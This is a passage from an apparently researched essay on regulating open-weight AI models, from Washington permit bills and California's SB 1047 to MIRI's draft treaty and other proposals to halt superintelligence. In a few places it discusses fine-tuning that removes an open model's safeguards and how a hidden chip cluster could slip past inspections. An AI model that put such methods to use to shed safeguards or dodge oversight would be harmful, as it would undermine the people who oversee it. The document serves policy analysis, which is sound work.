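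The announcement does not mention open weights, but Green-Lowe complained that American law lets a company publish an AI system's source code without even claiming that the system is safe. This suggests that he wanted the permit to cover open releases by the largest developers. Under such a permit, a developer would have had to persuade an auditor that its safeguards would still work after outsiders had the weights.

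The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls the bill "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress, but roughly the minimum needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The exemption fits poorly with that claim, because a developer could plausibly reach a dangerous capability for far less than $1 billion, given how little compute DeepSeek-V3 needed. A limit based on spending would miss that developer, whether or not it published the weights.

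The group published a cost estimate with the bill. Green-Lowe argued elsewhere that the delay would be short. When he discussed whether American caution would let China catch up, he used three extra weeks of testing as his example. He also thought the bill would increase America's lead, since its security rules would make it harder for Chinese developers to acquire American technology. That argument holds for theft but not for open releases below $1 billion, which Chinese developers could still have downloaded.

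### Four hundred meetings and no sponsor

No member of Congress introduced either bill. The group had held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill by the April 2024 launch and 406 by spring 2025. Many of the 406 were repeat visits, because the group tried to see most of the staff responsible for AI about once a quarter. Green-Lowe was surprised by how many staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe.

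The meetings also influenced what the group asked for. It had started in 2023 by talking about a "stop button", but Green-Lowe found that proposing a ban or pause on superintelligence got "blank stares" and quickly ended the conversation, while proposing mandatory audits got him invited back. He still wanted the government to be able to order a pause. The bill's chip reports and technical staff would have helped, because without them officials had no list of the country's data centres and would need months to find out whom to stop.

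The Center for AI Policy's clearest results were small. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their own bills, such as giving a safety office more power or keeping safety officials financially independent. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would break Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed supporter of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for synthetic DNA sellers to check their customers.

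There is little sign that the permit system itself spread. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators introduced a bill on extreme risks from frontier models that counts an open-source release as deployment. But the bill followed a framework the senators had published in April, the same month the Center launched its own bill, so they probably didn't borrow from it. Green-Lowe himself stressed that Romney's bill dealt with weapons of mass destruction, not with AI that escapes human control.

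A 2026 draft resembles the first step of the Center's 2025 bill but has no permit at the end. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes licensed private auditors who would review whether companies follow their own safety frameworks and whether those measures are adequate. Several groups had proposed private audits by then, so the resemblance is weak evidence of the Center's influence.

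### Why the group closed

*Introducing the Center for AI Policy and We're Hiring* (2023) had described the Center for AI Policy as short of money. In spring 2025, Green-Lowe warned that it would have to shut down within 30 days unless it found more funding. In June, it stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000 in all. It kept a small reserve to continue reviewing important bills in confidence.

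In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), a former employee examined why the group closed. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. The author had first blamed funders for opposing advocacy in general, but gave the group's own mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew how funders made decisions.

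Funders had reservations about lobbying. A clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a party-political issue or help pass a bad law, whereas a failed research project usually wastes only money. Some also feared that one group's meetings would use up the time that staffers had for others. The author, who estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy, thought these concerns justified a higher standard for advocacy groups, but not one that so few could meet. Tax law also made small donations harder to attract, because Americans cannot deduct gifts to an organisation that lobbies as freely as the Center did.

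The author considered the loss of the model bill one of the worst effects of the closure, and knew of no other advocacy group still developing such a comprehensive law.

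## The open-source backlash and the government's answer, 2023 to 2025

Opposition began before Gladstone AI or the Center for AI Policy published their plans. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots, published a long rebuttal in July 2023, days after a group of researchers released a paper proposing licences for frontier models. Companies, academics and non-profits later made similar arguments to the federal government and California's legislature, and in July 2025 the White House endorsed open weights.

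### Concentration of power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) accepted for the sake of argument that AI may become enormously powerful. Howard argued that nobody can build a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can build a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore allow the public only a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while staff at a few companies keep the full model. They can alter it, study it and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a reason to steal the weights or get a job at one of the companies. Howard also feared that the board issuing the licences might become the most powerful group in the world.

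This is hard to reconcile with Howard's own estimate that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could have afforded. At that price, full access would have spread well beyond a few firms. But training costs have risen since, and universities, small companies and the public would have been excluded either way.

Advocates of permits reply that publication also gives attackers the full model, and that a company with a permit is at least accountable to someone. Howard expected some people to misuse open models but thought the much larger number of well-meaning users would spot and counter the threats. The underlying disagreement is about whether defence can keep up with attack. In software it often can, because a fix can reach millions of computers within days. It would be harder with a new virus, which one group could release long before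 anyone had made and distributed a vaccine.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Howard also argued that a model is only a mathematical function, which cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. He concluded that the law should punish harmful uses and set rules for risky ones, such as medicine. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made the same argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), comparing a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every bomb, he argued, they would stop making useful motors, and the public would lose products such as blenders.

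The 2023 licensing paper had already addressed this argument. It argued that rules for particular sectors were valuable but would probably miss some of the most severe risks, because nobody can tell what a new model can do without intensive testing. Rules on use also depend on deterrence. Someone planning a biological attack is already willing to break the law, so another law against misuse is unlikely to stop them.

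Howard answered that the government should guard the equipment an attacker would need, such as benchtop DNA printers that could help someone make a dangerous virus. He argued that this would be a big job but less invasive than controlling computers. This is a good answer for biological weapons, but it works less well for cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

Ng conceded that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes an open model's safeguards. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gave the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model whose answers followed the Communist Party line on Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs. Outsiders fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version's answers called Taiwan a sovereign state and described the detention camps. Howard concluded that the original developer could not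 reasonably be held responsible for what others did with a model. An advocate of permits could use the same example to argue that somebody has to judge a model before its release.

### Security through openness

In August 2024 the software company Mozilla, Hugging Face and the non-profit research group EleutherAI wrote to California's legislators, arguing that open models are safer partly because researchers, civil society and regulators can test them directly (Mozilla 2024). This kind of testing has worked well for open-source software, where outsiders find flaws that the makers missed.

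NTIA, the Commerce Department agency, accepted much of this in its 2024 report. It noted that Llama 2 had enabled outside research on using human feedback to train models to behave as people want, and that most useful testing requires the weights. Advocates answer that finding a flaw helps less when the developer cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

Governments could instead give approved researchers access to the weights or to a special service. This would preserve some of the benefit, though it would favour well-connected people. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told NTIA that many academic developers of biology models lacked the money and staff to run such a service.

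### Losing ground to China

The argument about China changed most between 2023 and 2025. Supporters of restrictions pointed out that an open release gives Chinese developers an expensive American model for free, which undermines controls on AI chip exports to China. NTIA agreed that this could happen, and wrote in July 2024 that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. OpenAI told the agency that hosting its models had helped it disrupt hackers linked to foreign governments. NTIA noted that those hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available.

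Opponents said that if the United States stopped publishing model weights, developers elsewhere would build on Chinese models, and China would gain influence by setting technical standards. Signs of this were already visible in June 2024, when Howard counted two Chinese models among the three strongest open ones. A year later, most start-ups building on open models used China's Qwen models, according to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, a commentary by a researcher who wanted the United States to fund better open models.

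By then Chinese companies could already build strong models, so an American ban would have protected fewer secrets. It would also have removed much of those companies' competition. The advocates' remaining answer was an international agreement.

### Who had money at stake

Many opponents would have lost money under a ban. Meta published the leading American open models, Hugging Face's business was hosting open models, and Stability AI and Mistral had built their businesses on releasing their own. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Mistral. Ng ran a fund that created AI start-ups, and Howard had co-founded an AI research company. EleutherAI had less of a commercial stake.

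Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in 2024. Lobbying reports do not break down a company's spending by bill, so outsiders cannot tell how much companies spent on the fight over open weights. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation in general.

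Howard pointed out that the 2023 licensing paper had many authors with ties to OpenAI or Google, which kept their best models closed and might have gained from a rule against open rivals. But both companies opposed the California bill in 2024, so support for regulation did not simply depend on whether a developer kept its models closed.

### The federal consultation

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. NTIA (2024) asked for comments on 26 February and received 332, from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and many smaller organisations. Meyer and Tsang (2024) report in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, an analysis from the law firm Fenwick, that many of the comments strongly supported open models. People who answer such requests tend to have a stake in the outcome, so the comments are a poor guide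 to public opinion.

NTIA considered whether to restrict, monitor or actively promote open weights, and on 30 July 2024 it recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. A ban at that point would also have cut off the research needed to settle the question, and might have pushed investment and talent abroad. But promotion alone would have left the government unprepared if a dangerous model appeared.

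The agency set out a procedure in three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government studies what models can do and how people use them. It encourages audits of the best closed models, and requires them where the law allows, because those models show what open ones will soon be able to do.
2. **Evaluate it.** For each risk, officials choose warning signs and a threshold for each sign. They also track how far open models are behind closed ones.
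3. **Act.** If a threshold is crossed, officials consider restricting the weights or reducing the risk in some other way.

NTIA did not want to rely on model size or compute alone. Biden's order covered models with at least "tens of billions" of parameters, but the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 already beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

### What would justify a restriction

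Under NTIA's test, restricting open weights is justified only if their added risk substantially outweighs their added benefit. Officials should also ask whether they could block the harm more easily at a later stage, such as by controlling a chemical. Any restriction would need to survive a free-speech challenge and would work much better if other countries adopted it. NTIA's *Recommendations* suggests that courts would be more likely to accept a rule based on what a model does, such as evading human control, than one based on what it expresses.

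In an appendix, NTIA used a grid to work through the example of a model that helps someone make a weapon. The response depends on how much training the person still needs and how easily they can get the materials. NTIA offered the grid to show the method, not as a policy.

| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or specialised bachelor's degree | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
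|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
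| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

Each entry lists what officials might restrict. "Models" means both open weights and access to closed models, and "fine-tuning" means customers' fine-tuning of hosted models. No entry lists models where only someone with a doctorate could use them to make the weapon, presumably because few people have that training and those people need less help. In the bottom row, the materials are already tightly controlled, so only models are left to restrict.

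NTIA's approach was more precise than most of the advocates' proposals, which relied on a compute figure or a general exam score, but its weakness was that it needed someone to carry it out. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and it left the thresholds to other agencies. Less than six months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the study.

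### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the most public test of the charge that safety groups wanted to ban open source. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in early 2024, with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as a co-sponsor. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the final version added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model of that summer, was trained with less than 40% of the threshold compute, so Meta could have published it without meeting any of the bill's requirements.

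The early text was still a serious threat to future open models. It required a "kill switch" for any covered model that the developer could not certify as safe. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, the switch had to reach every copy and derivative "on all computers and storage devices". A developer that had published its weights could not have met this requirement.

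Legislators amended the bill five times between 5 June and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The final text is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| | March version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Every copy and derivative | Only those the developer controls |
| Safety claims | A finding that the model is safe, certified under penalty of perjury | Reasonable care, and a yearly statement of compliance |
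| Public release | Unlawful if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Much the same |
| Fine-tuned versions | Original developer must guard against misuse | Anyone who uses at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spends over $10 million on fine-tuning takes on a developer's duties |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Nine-member board with one seat for the open-source community |

"Critical harm" meant, for example, mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, in effect a simple test of marginal risk. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute (about $10 million for the cheapest covered model),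 or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

#### Was it a ban?

Industry groups wrongly complained that developers would have to prove a model safe before training it, which would have made training impossible. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that developers only had to decide whether they could find the model safe, and could still train it with safeguards if they could not.

Howard argued in June that the bill would either miss nearly all large models or, if the state read it more broadly, block every large open one. The first claim relied on wording that seemed to exclude models trained only to predict text and not yet turned into products. Howard later added a note explaining that the wording was a drafting error and that the original definition was meant for whole systems.

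Other objections remained after the amendments. Meyer and Tsang thought it was unclear when a developer still "controls" a model it has published, and what counts as reasonable protection against unsafe changes if the purpose of a release is to let people make changes. After the bill passed at the end of August, Mozilla still warned of serious harm to open source.

By 1a3orn's test of whether anyone could comply and still publish, the March version of the bill came close to banning publication of any model that its developer could not certify as safe. The final version did not ban open release as such, but it would probably have banned publishing a model that could greatly help someone build a biological weapon, because the developer had to consider what others could do by altering the model and had no reliable way to stop them. Supporters could reasonably say that this was the bill's purpose,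 and opponents could reasonably reply that "unreasonable risk" was vague enough to make a cautious company keep a safe model closed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 because of concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were deployed in high-risk settings. Howard and Ng had made a similar argument for regulating how models are used.

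### Did the proposals create their own opposition?

Some people in the AI safety community came to think that their side had provoked the backlash. In their view, its hostility to open source helped turn effective accelerationism, an online movement for the fastest possible AI progress, from anonymous accounts into an organised political force. People in Silicon Valley had resented their critics for years, but organised only when they had specific proposals to fight. SB 1047 also drew in some principled libertarians who had no interest in internet memes.

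The same critics advised anyone who expects the main danger to come from large companies or governments to mostly leave open source alone, even if that means accepting some risk from it. They argued that demanding a rule that covers every possible disaster makes far more enemies than the extra safety justifies.

Others in the community were not convinced, arguing that people who passionately want faster AI have every reason to fight regulation and would have found another proposal to organise against. When asked for evidence, the theory's main proponent had only personal impressions from knowing people on both sides. One example was a flag daring the government to come and take people's graphics chips, which concerns limits on hardware at least as much as publishing weights. The advice also seemed to assume that open models came from small groups of hackers, although the largest publisher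 was Meta.

Commercial interests are another reason for doubt, since Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had a financial reason to oppose a ban with or without a slogan. But those interests don't explain all the opposition. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, but objected to its effect on open source. Safety groups might have kept such allies, or at least kept them neutral, with a bill that clearly exempted open weights. This suggests that the proposals broadened the opposition, even if they did not create it.

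### The White House plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, with a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" (reproduced in full by Interconnects). The section gives reasons that opponents of restrictions had used for two years: start-ups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, companies and public bodies can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that America therefore needs leading ones "founded on American values".

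Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that the plan's endorsement of open-sourcing surprised some observers, because members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from America's shared knowledge. Arguments about China had helped both sides of the debate in 2024. The White House now used them mainly in favour of release, six months after DeepSeek's open models had alarmed American investors.

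For advocates of permits, the most important sentence left the decision "whether and how to release an open or closed model" fundamentally to the developer. Gladstone AI and the Center for AI Policy had asked for the opposite. The practical measures were modest. Officials would try to make it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power, and NTIA, which had studied when to restrict open weights a year earlier, would help small businesses adopt them.

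The plan was a statement of policy, so Congress or a later president could still choose differently. It also directed a federal testing centre to assess frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it set no threshold of risk at which the government would restrict a model's weights.

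## The plans of ControlAI, MIRI and the pause campaigns, October 2024 to 2026

The Center for AI Policy wanted officials to judge powerful models one at a time, but three other groups wanted to stop the development of more capable AI altogether, for decades if necessary. ControlAI is a campaign group in London, MIRI is a research institute in Berkeley, and PauseAI is an international protest movement founded in 2023. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. Open weights are a secondary issue in their plans, but a difficult one, because a published model or method could undo a halt.

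### How publication could undo a halt

If governments stopped all large training runs, anyone with a strong open-weight model could still improve it with much less computing power than a large run needs. A newly published training method could also let a small group do what had previously required a large data centre. If a published model were dangerous merely to run, governments would have to monitor every computer capable of running it.

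Gladstone AI's breakout argument used similar reasoning, but Gladstone expected a regulator to raise its limits as evidence of safety accumulated. A halt that lasts for decades has to remain effective through many more releases and discoveries.

### ControlAI's A Narrow Path

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. It assumes that AI could cause human extinction and sets out a plan meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years, with countries cooperating instead of one imposing its will on the rest. In the first phase, Safety, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of AI that nobody can control. They would then establish a treaty system before anyone tried to build much more powerful AI.

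The Safety phase has four conditions:

- no AI systems that improve other AI systems
- no AI systems that can break out of their environment
- no "unbounded" systems, whose abilities and behaviour nobody can predict reliably
- a limit on general intelligence, to keep AI below a superhuman level across general tasks

National regulators would enforce the four conditions through permits. None of the conditions mentions weights, but a developer of a capable open model would struggle to meet them. It could hardly promise that the model would stay within its environment, because anyone who downloads the weights can choose that environment and retrain the model. By 1a3orn's test of whether anyone could comply and still publish, the conditions come close to banning the release of any model strong enough to raise these concerns.

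The rule against AI improving AI restricts what users do. Someone who used a downloaded model to help train a better one would break the rule, and the original developer would have no way of knowing.

One critic concluded that the treaty relied on unrealistic assumptions about how China's one-party state works. Without China's agreement, the treaty's conditions would not bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models.

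### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI wants a treaty and an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, for example one billion parameters, and deployments after testing. Developers could train general-purpose models more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee the models' safety.

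PauseAI counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has over 10¹² parameters, took over 10²⁵ FLOP to train or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. A single test would not be enough. For example, the first stage of training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took just under 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model has well over 10¹² parameters.

These provisions do not single out open weights. If publishing weights counts as deployment, it would need the agency's approval, and a downloadable model would be harder to approve because the agency could not reverse its decision. PauseAI also proposes eventually limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, an idea MIRI developed in much more detail.

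### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four members of MIRI's technical governance team, contains a draft treaty of 15 articles with a commentary on each. Much of the treaty's structure comes from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

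The draft sorts new models by training compute. The examples below use the standard estimate from earlier sections, except for gpt-oss-120b, whose figure comes from Scher and colleagues.

| Training compute | Rule for a new model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens (6 × 10²¹) |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | Smallest Llama 3.1 (7.2 × 10²³) |
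| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴), gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10²⁴) |

The limits in MIRI's draft are far stricter than those in earlier proposals. Gladstone's example rules banned training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a threshold ten times higher than MIRI's. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have let Meta publish the smallest Llama 3.1 model without a permit. Under MIRI's draft, Meta would have needed written permission from two governments just to train it.

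Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit slightly below the training compute of the leading open models of 2025, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and they expected methods to improve before any agreement took effect. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but accept compute as the available substitute. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what already exists.

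#### Approval and inspection

A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle band would go through several steps:

1. The developer's government reports the planned run to the coalition's technical body and gives its staff supervised access to all the code and data.
2. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
3. American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site, each approve the run in writing, refuse it or ask for changes.
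4. The technical body may monitor the training, ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities.

The technical body could allow exceptions for work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology. Its head could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments approved it.

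To catch secret training, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The commentary shows how this limit fits the training thresholds. Under favourable assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice, or roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for all sixteen. Reaching 10²² FLOP then takes

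10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, about two years. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but it would need great patience to break the outright ban.

Inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and checks on what the chips were computing. The two leading governments could jointly order an inspection of a suspicious site, and its host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Informants and their families could get asylum.

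#### Models already released

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They concede it is "not feasible to prevent people from using" models whose weights are already public. Their draft would instead limit further training, allowing anyone to add up to 10²² FLOP to an existing model without approval and up to 10²³ FLOP with approval.

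Training V4-Pro takes about 6 × (49 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so under the cap a user could train it on another 34 billion tokens without telling anyone. Removing a model's safeguards normally takes far less training. The cap is meant to prevent large improvements, and would do little to stop a criminal who wanted a model that never refuses.

#### What the draft leaves out

No article of the draft prohibits publishing weights. Publication would hardly be an issue for the largest new models, because nobody could lawfully train them. A company that got permission to train a smaller model could apparently publish its weights, unless the inspectors had required secrecy as a condition of approval. The draft has no guidance on when they should require it.

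The more serious gap concerns closed models that already exist when the agreement starts. Several companies would own models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft does not clearly stop them from publishing the weights the next day. Governments would promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and they might argue that such a release broke this promise. But a rule this important should not depend on a general phrase. A release would also defeat an extra measure that Scher and colleagues suggest, stopping countries outside the agreement from using AI models through an API.

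Open weights do appear in a separate list of steps governments could start on now. One is for the United States and China to develop standards for open-weight models and for testing them, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is much milder than a ban and closer to what NTIA recommended in 2024.

#### The ban on publishing research

MIRI's draft is much stricter about methods. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, help people train models outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Governments would have to stop people from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

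Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They consider it necessary here because the compute needed for a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen chips could then train it in about a week, and the limits on training would no longer work. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

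The ban looks more practical given how few people it would mainly affect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview them and track where they worked. It would be much harder to watch the tens of thousands who attend AI conferences, or a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers.

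#### Penalties

Each country would choose its own penalties for banned research, but they would have to be proportionate and severe enough to deter it. The commentary says the penalties may need to be harsh and cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provides for fines and prison. The draft sets no penalty for publishing weights because it does not make that an offence.

Under the draft, governments that broke the agreement would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on their AI hardware. Scher and colleagues include these penalties because they think that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that spelling out the consequences makes deterrence work better.

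### Mark and Scher on weights and research

Two months before the draft treaty appeared, Aaron Scher co-wrote the legal study that compared AI permits with those for aircraft and medicines. Mark and Scher also examined whether the US government could classify AI research, as it classifies nuclear research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, new information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone produces it, even outside government. Mark and Scher use permits and classification as examples of what a legislature might do and don't specifically endorse prioritizing them.

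They think courts would accept a permit requirement for releasing weights if the rules were clear, officials decided promptly, companies could appeal to a judge and the government had to justify any refusal. A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend, because courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government cannot yet show that AI research meets this standard.

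MIRI's draft treaty relies heavily on the restriction that American courts are most likely to reject, and omits the one they would more readily accept. The United States could sign such a treaty, but it would still need domestic laws that could survive a court challenge.

Like the DeCSS case, the best-known American case shows how hard it is to suppress research, even with an early court order. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

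Mark and Scher say Congress would have to pass a new law for either policy. Gladstone had hoped the president could use the Defense Production Act in the meantime, but Mark and Scher read that law as a way to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products from the public. Weights are also hard to describe as a scarce material, since anyone who has them can copy them.

They also worry that an agency would be too slow. A major federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days or more open for public comment, and another 90 days in a final review. Several new models could appear in that time. They want Congress to exempt the agency from these steps, which would make it faster but also remove a chance for open-weight developers to object.

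### The plans compared

| | Main limit | Who decides | Publishing weights | Publishing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Four conditions on what AI can do | National regulators, later an international body | Not among the conditions, but hard to reconcile with them | Not among the conditions |
| PauseAI | GPT-4's level, unless safety is guaranteed | International agency | Needs approval if it counts as deployment | Limited eventually |
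| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | United States and China | No specific rule | Banned for restricted topics |
| Mark and Scher's examples | Left to the legislature | US agency | Needs a permit | Classified if dangerous |

### From superintelligence to today's weights

Someone could agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet and still see no reason to stop companies from publishing current models. None of these models is a superintelligence, and MIRI's draft lets people keep using them. An advocate of restricting publication therefore has to explain how publishing today's models would affect a later halt.

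One explanation is that released models can gain abilities their developers never tested. The LessWrong discussion *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024. By February 2025, people could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 worked examples. Nobody could have done this when Meta released it. On this view, regulators should judge an open model by how much training went into it, because its current test scores don't reliably predict what people will later get it to do.

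The example also exposes a weakness in MIRI's cap on further training. If each worked example contained 10,000 tokens and the model went through the set five times, the fine-tuning would take

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

That is about one eightieth of the amount anyone could use without approval. The draft would therefore depend on its research ban to keep such techniques from becoming public. If the ban failed, people could use the techniques to improve weights that had already been published.

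Scher and colleagues make a related argument for stopping development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. After that, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would take much more invasive surveillance. If the model's weights were public, even close supervision of large data centres might not be enough. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence very much. Open models have improved a good deal since then, which makes that judgement less reassuring.

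These arguments show that open releases could make a later halt harder, but not that a publication ban would be useful by itself. Without a halt, the leading companies could keep working towards superintelligence in private. Once a halt was working, the limits on training would provide most of the protection. A ban would matter most in the years before a halt, because it would reduce the number of strong models in circulation when the halt began. The Center for AI Policy gave much the same reason in 2023 for not wanting the best open model to improve. People who think a halt is unlikely have little reason to accept the drawbacks of a ban.

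#### Objections and replies

In a letter on open weights, Microsoft (2026) accepts that developers lose control of what they release but opposes prohibition, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. Scher and colleagues had answered a similar argument by saying that attack may take far fewer resources than defence in some fields, such as biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, as they might in computer security, attackers could do great damage first. This is a good reason for caution about particular abilities, but it does not show that every model above 10²⁴ FLOP is dangerous.

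AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to how precautionary rules use thresholds. Many laws exempt cheap or small models, but developers of open models that exceed the threshold can face uncertain liability and have no clear way to comply. This gives them a reason to keep a capable model private, even if it may be safe. MIRI would reply that the limit has to be low because nobody knows where the danger begins, but developers would still have that reason to withhold models that may be safe.

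Özcan and colleagues propose release in tiers, with more openness for models whose developers have demonstrated their safety. MIRI relies on compute mainly because nobody can test a model before training it. That reason applies less to publication, because anyone deciding whether to publish a model has a finished one to examine. The Llama example is the strongest objection to the proposal, since a test in July 2024 would have missed abilities that users could add seven months later. A regulator could leave a wide margin for such gains, but would have to guess how large it should be.

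The objection about power is harder to answer for a publication ban than for a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. A worldwide halt would prevent anyone from gaining that power, but a ban on open release alone would leave it with the companies that already have the best models, as Howard warned in 2023.

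### Support among lawmakers

ControlAI has had its clearest success in Britain. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and in December The Guardian reported that more than 100 supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is a much better result than that of the Center for AI Policy, which never found a sponsor for its bill in Washington, though signing a statement is easier for a politician than introducing a law. ControlAI's statement warned about superintelligence and did not mention weights, so the signatures are weak evidence of support for a publication ban.

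PauseAI's best-known result in Parliament was a letter it organised accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety testing. TIME reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had signed it. The letter also had nothing to do with open release, since it concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights Google has never published.

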